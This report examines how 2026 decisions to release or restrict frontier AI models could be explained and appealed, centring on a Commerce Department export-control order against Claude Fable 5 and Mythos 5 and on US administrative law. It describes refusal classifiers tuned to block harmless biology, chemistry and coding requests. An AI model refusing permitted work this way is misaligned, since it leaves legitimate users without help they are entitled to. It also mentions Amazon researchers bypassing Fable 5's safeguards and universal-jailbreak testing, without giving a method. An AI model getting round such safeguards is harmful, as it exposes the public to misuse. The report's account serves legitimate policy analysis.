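# Reasons and Appeals for Decisions to Release or Restrict Frontier AI Models

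## What a deployment decision is and what it means to contest one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build these models, and each has mostly decided for itself when a new model is ready for outsiders to use. In 2026 the US government began to take part in those decisions. The same model can help a programmer repair software and help a criminal break into it, so releasing or restricting a model by mistake can do harm. Government agencies make decisions of similar weight, such as those about medicines or power plants, and administrative law gives people ways to challenge them. This report is about what it would take to let people challenge decisions about frontier models in a similar way.

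A deployment decision is a company's or government's decision about whether to make a model available, when, to whom and with what safeguards.

### The choices in a release

Releasing a model involves several choices, and Anthropic's handling of its 2026 models illustrates most of them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of a model called Claude Mythos Preview, staff spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model might damage the company's own systems, then opened an early version to internal use on 24 February. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April Anthropic therefore offered it only to selected partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. According to a footnote, the company's safety framework, its published policy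 on testing for severe risks, did not require it to withhold the model from everyone else.

General release followed in June, with added safeguards. Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to all users, with separate AI systems called classifiers that detect requests about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, and requests aimed at copying the model's abilities into a competitor. An older, weaker model answers those requests. Claude Mythos 5 went to the existing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

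Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the classifiers to catch some harmless requests so that it could release sooner. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but at launch they covered most questions about biology and chemistry. A biologist with access to Fable 5 could therefore still not get its answers on her own subject. The two-level arrangement has continued. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) invites organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for the less restricted version. Each application requires a separate decision about a named applicant, much as a licence application does.

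A company can also delay a release or withdraw a model already in use. OpenAI explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had planned a general release of its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026, but began with a small group of trusted partners because the US government asked it to. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers that month to comply with a government order.

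The remaining choice is to keep a model for internal use only. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep all future frontier models internal. This would deny outsiders access, but Mills also links unreleased models to some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Restricting a model to internal use is therefore also a deployment decision, though outsiders may never hear about it.

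### Who decides, and the errors they can make

Companies make most deployment decisions. A government can intervene with a restriction order, which has legal force and blocks, limits or withdraws access to a model, or it can simply ask the company to restrict access. In the GPT-5.6 case, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information's *Salesforce Employees Worry Over Anthropic's Invasion of Slack*. OpenAI complied but said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default.

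Whoever decides can make two kinds of mistake, and each harms different people. They can release a dangerous model or let a company release one, or they can restrict a model that people could have used safely.

| Decider | Releases or permits a dangerous model | Restricts a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Company | People harmed by misuse or accidents, many of whom are not customers; the company, if they sue or customers leave | People who would have used the model; the company, in lost sales |
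| Government | The same people; officials may take the blame but not the loss | The company and its customers, at home and abroad; security staff who would have used the model to find and fix flaws |

"Dangerous" and "safe" are shorthand in this table. A model's danger depends on who has it and how well its safeguards hold, and the evidence is often mixed at the time of the decision. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could find a universal jailbreak, meaning a general method for getting round the safeguards. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced none, yet the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had made progress towards one in a brief trial. Given those two results, reasonable people could disagree about whether to release the model.

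Restricting a model can weaken security as well as inconvenience users. OpenAI listed "cyber defenders" among the people whom the government's access process kept from the best tools. Decision-makers therefore cannot assume that restriction is safe by default, although the harm from a bad release may be far harder to undo.

### The five parts of contestability

A decision is contestable if the people it affects can learn of it and the reasons for it, respond to those reasons, and have someone independent confirm or change the decision. Contestability has five parts: notice, reasons, a record, an independent reviewer and a remedy. For example, a company might contest a government agency's order to stop offering a model to customers abroad.

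Notice means that affected people find out about the decision in time to respond. The company gets a letter, but its customers may find out only when the service stops working, which is too late to be of much use.

The agency must then give a statement of reasons when it decides, setting out the facts, the standard and the reasoning behind the decision. "Security concerns" would not be enough, because the company could not tell from that phrase which test result worried the agency or how much risk the agency was prepared to accept.

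The record is the evidence the agency had when it made its decision, such as test results, expert advice and the company's submissions. A reviewer needs it to check the stated reasons. Without a record, officials could decide first and look for support afterwards.

The reviewer has to be independent of the people who made the decision. The reviewer could be a court, a specialist tribunal or perhaps an expert panel. Finally, it must be able to grant a remedy by cancelling the order, sending it back for a new decision, or suspending it while the case continues (a stay). If the reviewer can only publish a critical opinion, the order remains in force.

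A decision can have some of these parts and lack others. A company that publishes a detailed system card has given reasons and part of a record, but no outsider can use them to get the decision changed.

The arguments for giving reasons and allowing appeals include fairness to the person affected and accuracy. vLex's *Procedural Due Process of Law, Civil* quotes US Supreme Court Justice Felix Frankfurter, who wrote in 1951 that nobody had devised a better instrument "for arriving at truth" than telling a person facing serious loss about the case against them and letting them answer it. This argument applies well to frontier models, because the company often knows more about its model than the agency does, and outside researchers may know things about the risks that neither has considered.

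Most writing on AI uses "contestability" to mean a person's ability to challenge a decision that an automated system made, or helped to make, about them. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) use it this way in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, which came out of a January 2024 workshop. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* describes one participant, a woman with severe physical disabilities, who spoke about how hard it was to challenge Idaho's Medicaid agency after it began to assess need with an automated process. A deployment decision differs because people make it about the software, and it may affect millions. Some of the advice still applies, such as keeping thorough records and giving notice that people can understand. Other parts do not, such as the call for a system to reproduce the same decision from the same inputs, because executives'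 deliberations can't be repeated in this way.

### What administrative law does

Administrative law governs how public bodies make decisions and how others can challenge those decisions. Its main US statute is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. The Act defines an agency as "each authority of the Government of the United States", excluding Congress, the courts and some others. The Commerce Department is an agency under the Act, but the Supreme Court has held that the President is not.

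The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) sets default procedures for agencies when they make general rules or decide individual cases. It also lets people harmed by an agency's action seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether the agency acted lawfully, fairly and with adequate reasons. *Scope of review*, a section of the U.S. Code, lets the court order an agency to take action it has unlawfully withheld, and set aside action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. The court cannot award money damages under the APA, so a company that defeated a restriction order this way would get its model back on the market but no compensation under the Act for lost sales.

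A court that reviews an agency's decision ordinarily checks the agency's reasoning rather than making the decision again. As the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains, the Supreme Court said in *State Farm*, the leading case on arbitrary-and-capricious review, that a court may not "substitute its judgment for that of the agency". The judges check whether the agency examined the relevant data and drew a rational connection between the facts and its choice, and they may consider only the grounds that the agency itself gave. If the explanation falls short, they typically cancel the decision or return it to the agency, which may reach the same result again with better reasons.

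Applied to a frontier model, this means that a judge would not ask whether the model is too dangerous to release. The judge would ask whether the agency had looked at the tests, dealt with the important objections and explained itself. A reviewer who decides afresh takes on the first question as well, and needs the expertise to answer it. (On the meaning of statutes courts do decide afresh, and since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling they no longer defer to the agency's reading.)

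The limited kind of review helps when the overseer knows less than the body it oversees. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that requiring agencies to give reasons and consider the whole record lets courts supervise them even when judges cannot tell whether a decision was correct. But a court can also uphold a mistaken decision if the agency explains it well enough.

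Apart from the APA, the Constitution's Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". This generally requires notice and a hearing before an impartial tribunal, according to FindLaw's *Procedural Due Process Under the Fifth Amendment*. Justia's *Procedural Due Process Civil* explains that in civil matters, courts decide how much procedure is required by weighing factors that include the private interest at stake and the risk that the chosen procedure will lead to a wrongful loss. Due process therefore gives much more protection to people from whom the government takes something than to people who wish it had acted against somebody else.

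### Why these rules do not ordinarily reach companies

The APA and the Due Process Clause constrain government, so people do not have the same right to challenge a company's decision that they have against an agency. A company that declines to sell a model, or sells one it should have held back, is using its own property, and no general rule of public law requires it to explain itself or offer an appeal. Other law still applies, including contract and liability for harm, and a legislature can impose specific duties.

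Courts rarely treat a private body as part of the state. In 2019 the Supreme Court considered a private organization that New York City had chosen to run public access television channels in Manhattan. Justia's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) summarizes the ruling: a government licence, a contract or extensive regulation does not make a private entity a state actor unless it performs a function that has traditionally belonged to government alone. Building and selling AI models seems to fall well outside that exception. An organization's size and public importance make little difference. vLex's *Procedural Due Process of Law, Civil (Update 1)* gives the example of the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which the Court declined to treat as a state actor although virtually all public universities belonged to it.

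The GPT-5.6 preview is hard to place on either side of this line. OpenAI could tell a customer who did not get access that the government had asked for the limit, while the government could say that OpenAI had agreed to it voluntarily, so it is not obvious whose decision the customer would be contesting.

### Objections, and an asymmetry

There are three main objections to giving deployment decisions this kind of procedure. First, the evidence may be too sensitive to disclose, because it would help attackers or because the government has classified it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that even the threshold for which models the US government previews is classified. Second, review takes time, and a dangerous model can do harm, or a useful one can go out of date, before the review ends. Third, companies and political factions may capture a formal procedure and bend the regulator's decisions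 towards their own interests.

The two errors also do not produce equally ready challengers. A company under a restriction order has the motive and the means to contest it, because it knows what it has lost, can put a figure on the loss and can afford lawyers. It may still prefer not to. OpenAI disliked the government's process in June but accepted it as the best route to a wider release within weeks.

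A release spreads small risks across many people who may never use the model, and US law gives them few ways to challenge it. To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which requires a concrete injury that is present or imminent. A general interest in good government is not enough. If an agency examines a model and decides not to act, courts presume that they cannot review that decision, according to the Congressional Research Service, though a statute with guidelines for the agency can overcome the presumption. If the company decided alone, there is no agency action to review. Officials might reasonably expect to be sued if they restrict a safe model but not if they permit a dangerous one. In that case, adding stronger judicial review to the present rules could tilt their decisions towards release.

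The group with no one to challenge a release on its behalf may be very large. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, for most partners in its cybersecurity programme, a major attack on the software each maintains could affect more than 100 million people. If a company released a model that made such an attack easier, hardly any of those people could show a court an injury on the day of release.

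## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes this as the first time Washington had used export controls to take a commercial AI product, rather than hardware, off the market. Export controls are rules on what people may send or disclose to other countries. Officials can impose them within hours, and Congress has exempted them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so Anthropic and its customers had few of the usual ways to contest the decision.

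### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. A person close to the company told Freifeld of Reuters that Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5 before the release and had received approval to deploy it.

By the end of that week, officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find flaws in software. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites several outlets' reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, first raised concerns with senior officials. In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a White House official said that officials checked the findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof".

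Senior officials then spent 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told him that this was a "bad decision".

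The Commerce Department's letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The licence requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's employees, but not permanent residents of the United States. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* adds that the requirement would last until the department sent another letter, and that Anthropic could apply for licences through the department's online portal. Breaking the order carried criminal and civil penalties.

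Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models that evening for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

Bloomberg made the letter public on 16 June. Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence, his legal authority and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order cancelled. The company, whose software team includes Canadians working in Canada, called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Anthropic did not join the suit.

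### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side in public. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious failure of Fable 5's safeguards. By Sacks's account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the failure or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. He said the flaw could help make a "cyber weapon" operable. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's response more than the flaw itself.

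Officials may have had another reason for the order. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that they also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It is not clear that better safeguards on Fable 5 would have addressed that concern.

Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, described a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company said other public models could find them without any bypass, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also objected that a standard of withdrawing models over narrow flaws would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect.

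After Anthropic had reviewed the report with Amazon and the government, its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disclosed on 30 June that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The first statement had not mentioned this. But every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's much weaker Haiku 4.5.

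Both sides agree that the bypass existed and that Anthropic kept the model on the market after officials asked it not to. They disagree about how dangerous the bypass was and whether asking for more time amounted to refusing to act. Anthropic has given more specific evidence, but it also has the most to lose, and the government has not published its own evidence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes a researcher who had read the findings and thought the Amazon team had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

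If weaker models could do the same thing, restricting Fable 5 would have done little to stop attackers. But Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so officials could reasonably have worried that a small gap in the safeguards pointed to a larger one. Anthropic's comparison shows that this technique added little, but it cannot rule out a more serious technique.

### The partial exemption and the withdrawal

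Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while Amodei kept a lower profile to reduce friction.

On 26 June Lutnick sent Brown a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed restricted. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick had concluded that appropriate safeguards were in place, but the letter did not describe them. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

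The department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Lutnick's stated reason, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, was his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users. He did not say what had changed since 12 June.

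The withdrawal letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

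Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but which also flags harmless coding requests more often. In September, Lutnick said he now trusted Anthropic, explaining that "they've done what we asked," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

### Is using a model an export?

The June 12 letter cited two legal provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a regulation at 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

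The order was much broader than that regulation would suggest, because it covered foreign nationals from every country, including US allies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) is somewhat more sympathetic. It finds some factual basis for the risk in what the public already knew about the models' hacking abilities, but no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

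In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), the four House members also asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology.

The main legal dispute is over what counts as an "export". When an engineer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question and receives an answer, the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model, stay on the servers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as access to a capability rather than possession of a technology. An export can also take place inside the United States, when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there (a "deemed export"). But a person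 who only types questions into Fable 5 never sees its weights or code.

The department's past statements favour Anthropic's customers here. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that potential access to a technology did not by itself count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. This suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it, though legislators also pass bills to clarify powers an agency may already have.

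The government could respond that access to a model sometimes gives away the technology itself. In distillation, a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival on the answers, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. The counterargument in Harvard Law Review is that the export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

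Another argument is that some of the model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as "technology", which the regulations define to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. However, the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers. The department could more easily have defended a control on the weights alone, but that would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers who could have fixed the flaw.

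### What the exemption leaves for a court

Another provision of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. 4821, exempts functions carried out under the Act's export control provisions from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of the APA. Those sections contain the rules on public notice and comment, formal hearings and judicial review, including the arbitrary-and-capricious test. The exemption does not cover section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so people can still request documents, subject to exceptions for classified and confidential material.

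Because of the exemption from the APA, a court has no ordinary way to review Anthropic's best factual point in the dispute over Fable 5, which was that other models could do the same thing. Under the APA, a court could have asked whether the department had considered this and why it restricted only one company's models.

Courts can still hear some claims, including the claim that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them. This is called an *ultra vires* claim, and it is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on the Entity List, the department's list of foreign parties that face export restrictions. The federal appeals court in Washington required the company to show that officials had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and refused to suspend the listing. In *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, Moloney (2025)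 expects courts to keep upholding broad national security decisions by BIS, even after the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on deference, but recommends that officials give listed companies reasons based on facts.

It may therefore not be enough for Legion to show that the department's reading of "export" is doubtful, or even probably wrong. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarizes Legion's claim that the order exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a separate law on economic sanctions. The sanctions law explicitly bans restrictions on "informational materials", and Legion argues that this ban protects Fable 5. But the department did not rely on that law in its letter, so the government can say that the ban is irrelevant.

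Constitutional claims also remain available, since the exemption covers only the APA. Anthropic could have argued that the government deprived it of property without due process by giving it no real chance to respond. It might also have raised a First Amendment free speech claim. Neither claim would necessarily have required a judge to decide how serious the bypass was.

No court appears to have ruled on Legion's claims, and the withdrawal may have ended the case in practice. Federal courts do not decide moot disputes, in which a ruling would no longer make a practical difference. The D.C. Circuit (2007), the same appeals court, dismissed a case brought by the company U.S. Ordnance after the State Department's later decisions left no reasonable expectation that the department would repeat the disputed actions. The court also vacated the lower court's opinion.

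Legion can respond that Lutnick expressly reserved the right to reimpose the order. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List after officials had removed him from it, because they had failed to show that they would not put him back for the same reasons. Legion would still have to show that it has standing as a customer.

### How contestable the order was

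Anthropic had a day of urgent calls as notice, but little of the evidence it needed to respond properly. Its customers had no notice. The shutdown also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. They had no opportunity to tell the department how losing it would harm them.

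In his letter, Lutnick stated the conclusion that the regulation requires, but not the facts that led to it. Press accounts of his reasons seem to conflict, but both can be right. Reuters reported that he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, states that he gave no basis for the restrictions.

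It is also unclear what record the department had. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says researchers from that center later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. The experts may have known less on 12 June, or officials may have had intelligence that the center did not. A reviewer would need the original evaluation to find out.

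Kessler also confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, so more departments might have reviewed an application from Anthropic to serve one customer in Canada than reviewed the order.

Nobody independent reviewed the order before the department withdrew it. The export regulations provide for an internal appeal, but it goes to the under secretary in charge of BIS, who would have been reviewing a letter signed by his own superior. Lutnick imposed the restriction, chose the exemptions and decided when to end it. Anthropic did get a remedy when its models came back, but Lutnick can enforce the conditions attached by reimposing the restriction. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the withdrawal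 letter set no criteria for restricting the models again and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

### What an appeal could have settled

Negotiation produced a better classifier, a technical fix that a judge could not have designed. It also got the models back in less than three weeks, which would have been difficult through an ordinary lawsuit. Anthropic had other reasons to avoid a long dispute, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to exclude it.

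The parties could reach a deal without agreeing on what had happened. Anthropic still maintains that the technique exposed only what weaker models could also do, and the government has never publicly accepted or rebutted this. An independent expert reviewer could have run the same tests on several models and published at least the conclusion. The finding would have helped Anthropic if its claim was right, and otherwise would have justified the order and warned other developers about a real danger.

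A reasoned decision on appeal could also have set a standard for how serious a flaw must be before the government may withdraw a model, and other companies could have relied on it. The House members asked whether the department had tested other companies' models in the same way, and what criteria it would use to lift the restriction. Anthropic and several partners are now drafting a common scale for the severity of flaws, based on factors such as how much a bypass adds to existing tools and how easily an attacker could use it. The scale would help, but it is voluntary and does not bind the department.

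It is also still unclear whether remote use of a model is legally an export, which matters to every company that sells AI services abroad. A court could have settled this, but Anthropic had little reason to press the point once its models were back, and its promises cover future models as well as the flaw that started the dispute. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the administration's supposedly voluntary process for testing models before release. Another developer that received such a letter would have to decide whether to comply without knowing whether the letter was lawful.

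## The duty to give reasons

The order in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June was so thinly explained that an agency without the Commerce Department's exemption from the APA would have struggled to defend it in court. The duty to give reasons comes from a few short provisions of the APA and from Supreme Court cases. How much an agency has to explain depends on the kind of decision it makes.

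### What the statute requires

The lightest duty is in section 555(e) of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. An agency that denies a written request made in connection with one of its proceedings must say so promptly and give "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". It can leave out the grounds when it is confirming an earlier denial or the reason is obvious. If a company asked for permission to offer a model to a hospital abroad, a refusal of two or three sentences might be enough. But the provision covers only refusals, so it would not apply to an order issued on an agency's own initiative, such as Lutnick's.

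5 U.S.C. § 557(c) requires much more of the agency, which must give findings, conclusions and reasons on every material issue of fact, law or discretion, so its decision resembles a court judgment. However, the section applies only after a formal hearing required by another statute, and no federal statute appears to require one before an agency restricts a frontier model.

Under section 558(c), an agency must normally give a company that holds a licence written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before starting proceedings to withdraw the licence. The agency can skip both steps when "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise", which it could probably argue in most disputes about a dangerous model.

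Many decisions about individual companies fall outside all these provisions. Courts still expect an explanation, because they cannot review a decision without knowing why the agency made it. But an agency cannot make up for a lack of legal power by giving good reasons. Bolinder (2026) argues that judges must identify the statute that authorizes an action and decide how far that authority extends before asking whether the agency explained itself well. In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, even a detailed account of the flaw would not have settled whether using a model remotely is an export.

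### Reasons given at the time

Under the *Chenery* rule, a court judges an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The rule is named after the Supreme Court case *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering plans to reorganize it. The Commission found no fraud but refused to let them exchange these shares for stock in the new company as other shareholders could. It said courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust to trade in this way.

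The Court found that earlier cases had established no such ban. The Commission then argued that its own experience with reorganizations justified the order. This may have been a good reason, but the Court would not uphold the order on that basis because the Commission had not given it as its reason for the order. Congress had assigned this judgment to the Commission, so the judges could not make it for the Commission.

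Courts do not treat other decision-makers this way. Stack (2007) notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws on grounds that Congress never stated, and that an appeal court can uphold a lower court's judgment even if that court gave the wrong reasons.

After losing, the Commission reconsidered and reached the same result, this time relying on its experience and on the statute. The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947, adding that an agency must state its grounds clearly enough that a court does not have to guess at them. The managers therefore received a better explanation but still did not get their shares. A company that defeats a restriction order for poor reasoning could likewise have the same restriction imposed again with better reasons, although it would at least know what evidence to answer the second time.

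### What counts as a bad reason

The leading case on the quality of an agency's reasons, *State Farm* (1983), was about car safety. In 1977 the government decided to require new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. Most manufacturers then chose a belt that people could easily detach. In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration concluded that too many people would detach it, and cancelled the whole requirement.

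The Supreme Court listed four failures that normally make a decision arbitrary:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It completely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence it had.
- Its explanation is too implausible to put down to a difference of opinion or to expertise.

The safety agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. Its doubts about detachable belts gave it no reason to drop airbags, which it still believed were effective. The Court did not expect the agency to examine every imaginable alternative, but the airbags-only option was already part of the existing rule. The Court disregarded several objections that car industry lawyers raised to an airbags-only rule because the agency had not relied on them.

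The Court was more sympathetic to the agency about the seatbelts. Surveys showed that drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones, but the agency doubted that the results would hold for everyone. The Court left that judgment to the agency's experts and accepted that an agency may act when the evidence is uncertain. But officials cannot just cite "substantial uncertainty"; they have to explain what evidence they have and how it leads to their choice. The agency had overlooked the obvious point that an automatic belt keeps working once someone reattaches it, while a driver has to remember to buckle a manual belt on every trip.

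An agency that restricted an entire model because of a flaw in its cybersecurity safeguards could be making the same mistake the safety agency made with airbags. The flaw might justify blocking cybersecurity requests, but the agency would need to explain why it also stopped people from using the model to draft contracts.

### Changing position

An agency can change its position, but it has to consider people who relied on the old one. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ended Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a programme that gave about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children protection from deportation and permission to work. The only reason stated by the acting secretary, Elaine Duke, was that the programme was illegal. Nine months later, after a court had found this explanation inadequate, her successor issued a memo that added policy reasons.

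In *DHS v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court refused to consider new reasons that the Department of Homeland Security gave after its original decision. When a court sends back a poorly explained decision, the agency can either explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision, which can rest on new reasons but must follow any procedure required for it. The department chose to defend its original decision, so it could not add new reasons.

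The Court then found two gaps in Duke's explanation. The legal objection concerned work permits and other benefits, but she had not considered ending only those benefits and continuing to protect people from deportation. She also had not considered how people had relied on the programme.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that making the department issue a new decision was an "idle and useless formality". The Court answered that people cannot respond properly to a decision if the reasons for it keep changing. Eidelson (2020) defends the Court against Kavanaugh's objection in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents*, though he had co-written a brief for some of the challengers.

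The *Regents* ruling would matter for an agency that approves a model and then restricts it. After the reported approval of Fable 5, an ordinary agency would have had to explain what it had learned since. The reliance argument would have been weaker, because customers had used the model for only three days. It would be much stronger for a model that hospitals or software companies had used for a year.

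### Contrived reasons

A statement of reasons can be clear and timely but still false. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the census. His stated reason was that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Census Bureau experts opposed the question and predicted it would reduce response rates among noncitizen households by 5.1%.

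In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court first held that Ross could reasonably overrule his experts because the evidence was uncertain, he had considered it, and the choice was his to make. But the record also showed that he had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, that his staff had asked other agencies to request it, and that the Justice Department had shown interest only after he personally contacted the attorney general. The Court concluded that the voting rights explanation "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back.

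Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two other justices, objected that the Court had never before rejected an adequate explanation because it doubted an official's sincerity. He worried that opponents of any major policy would now accuse officials of hiding their motives, and that courts would spend their time investigating these accusations.

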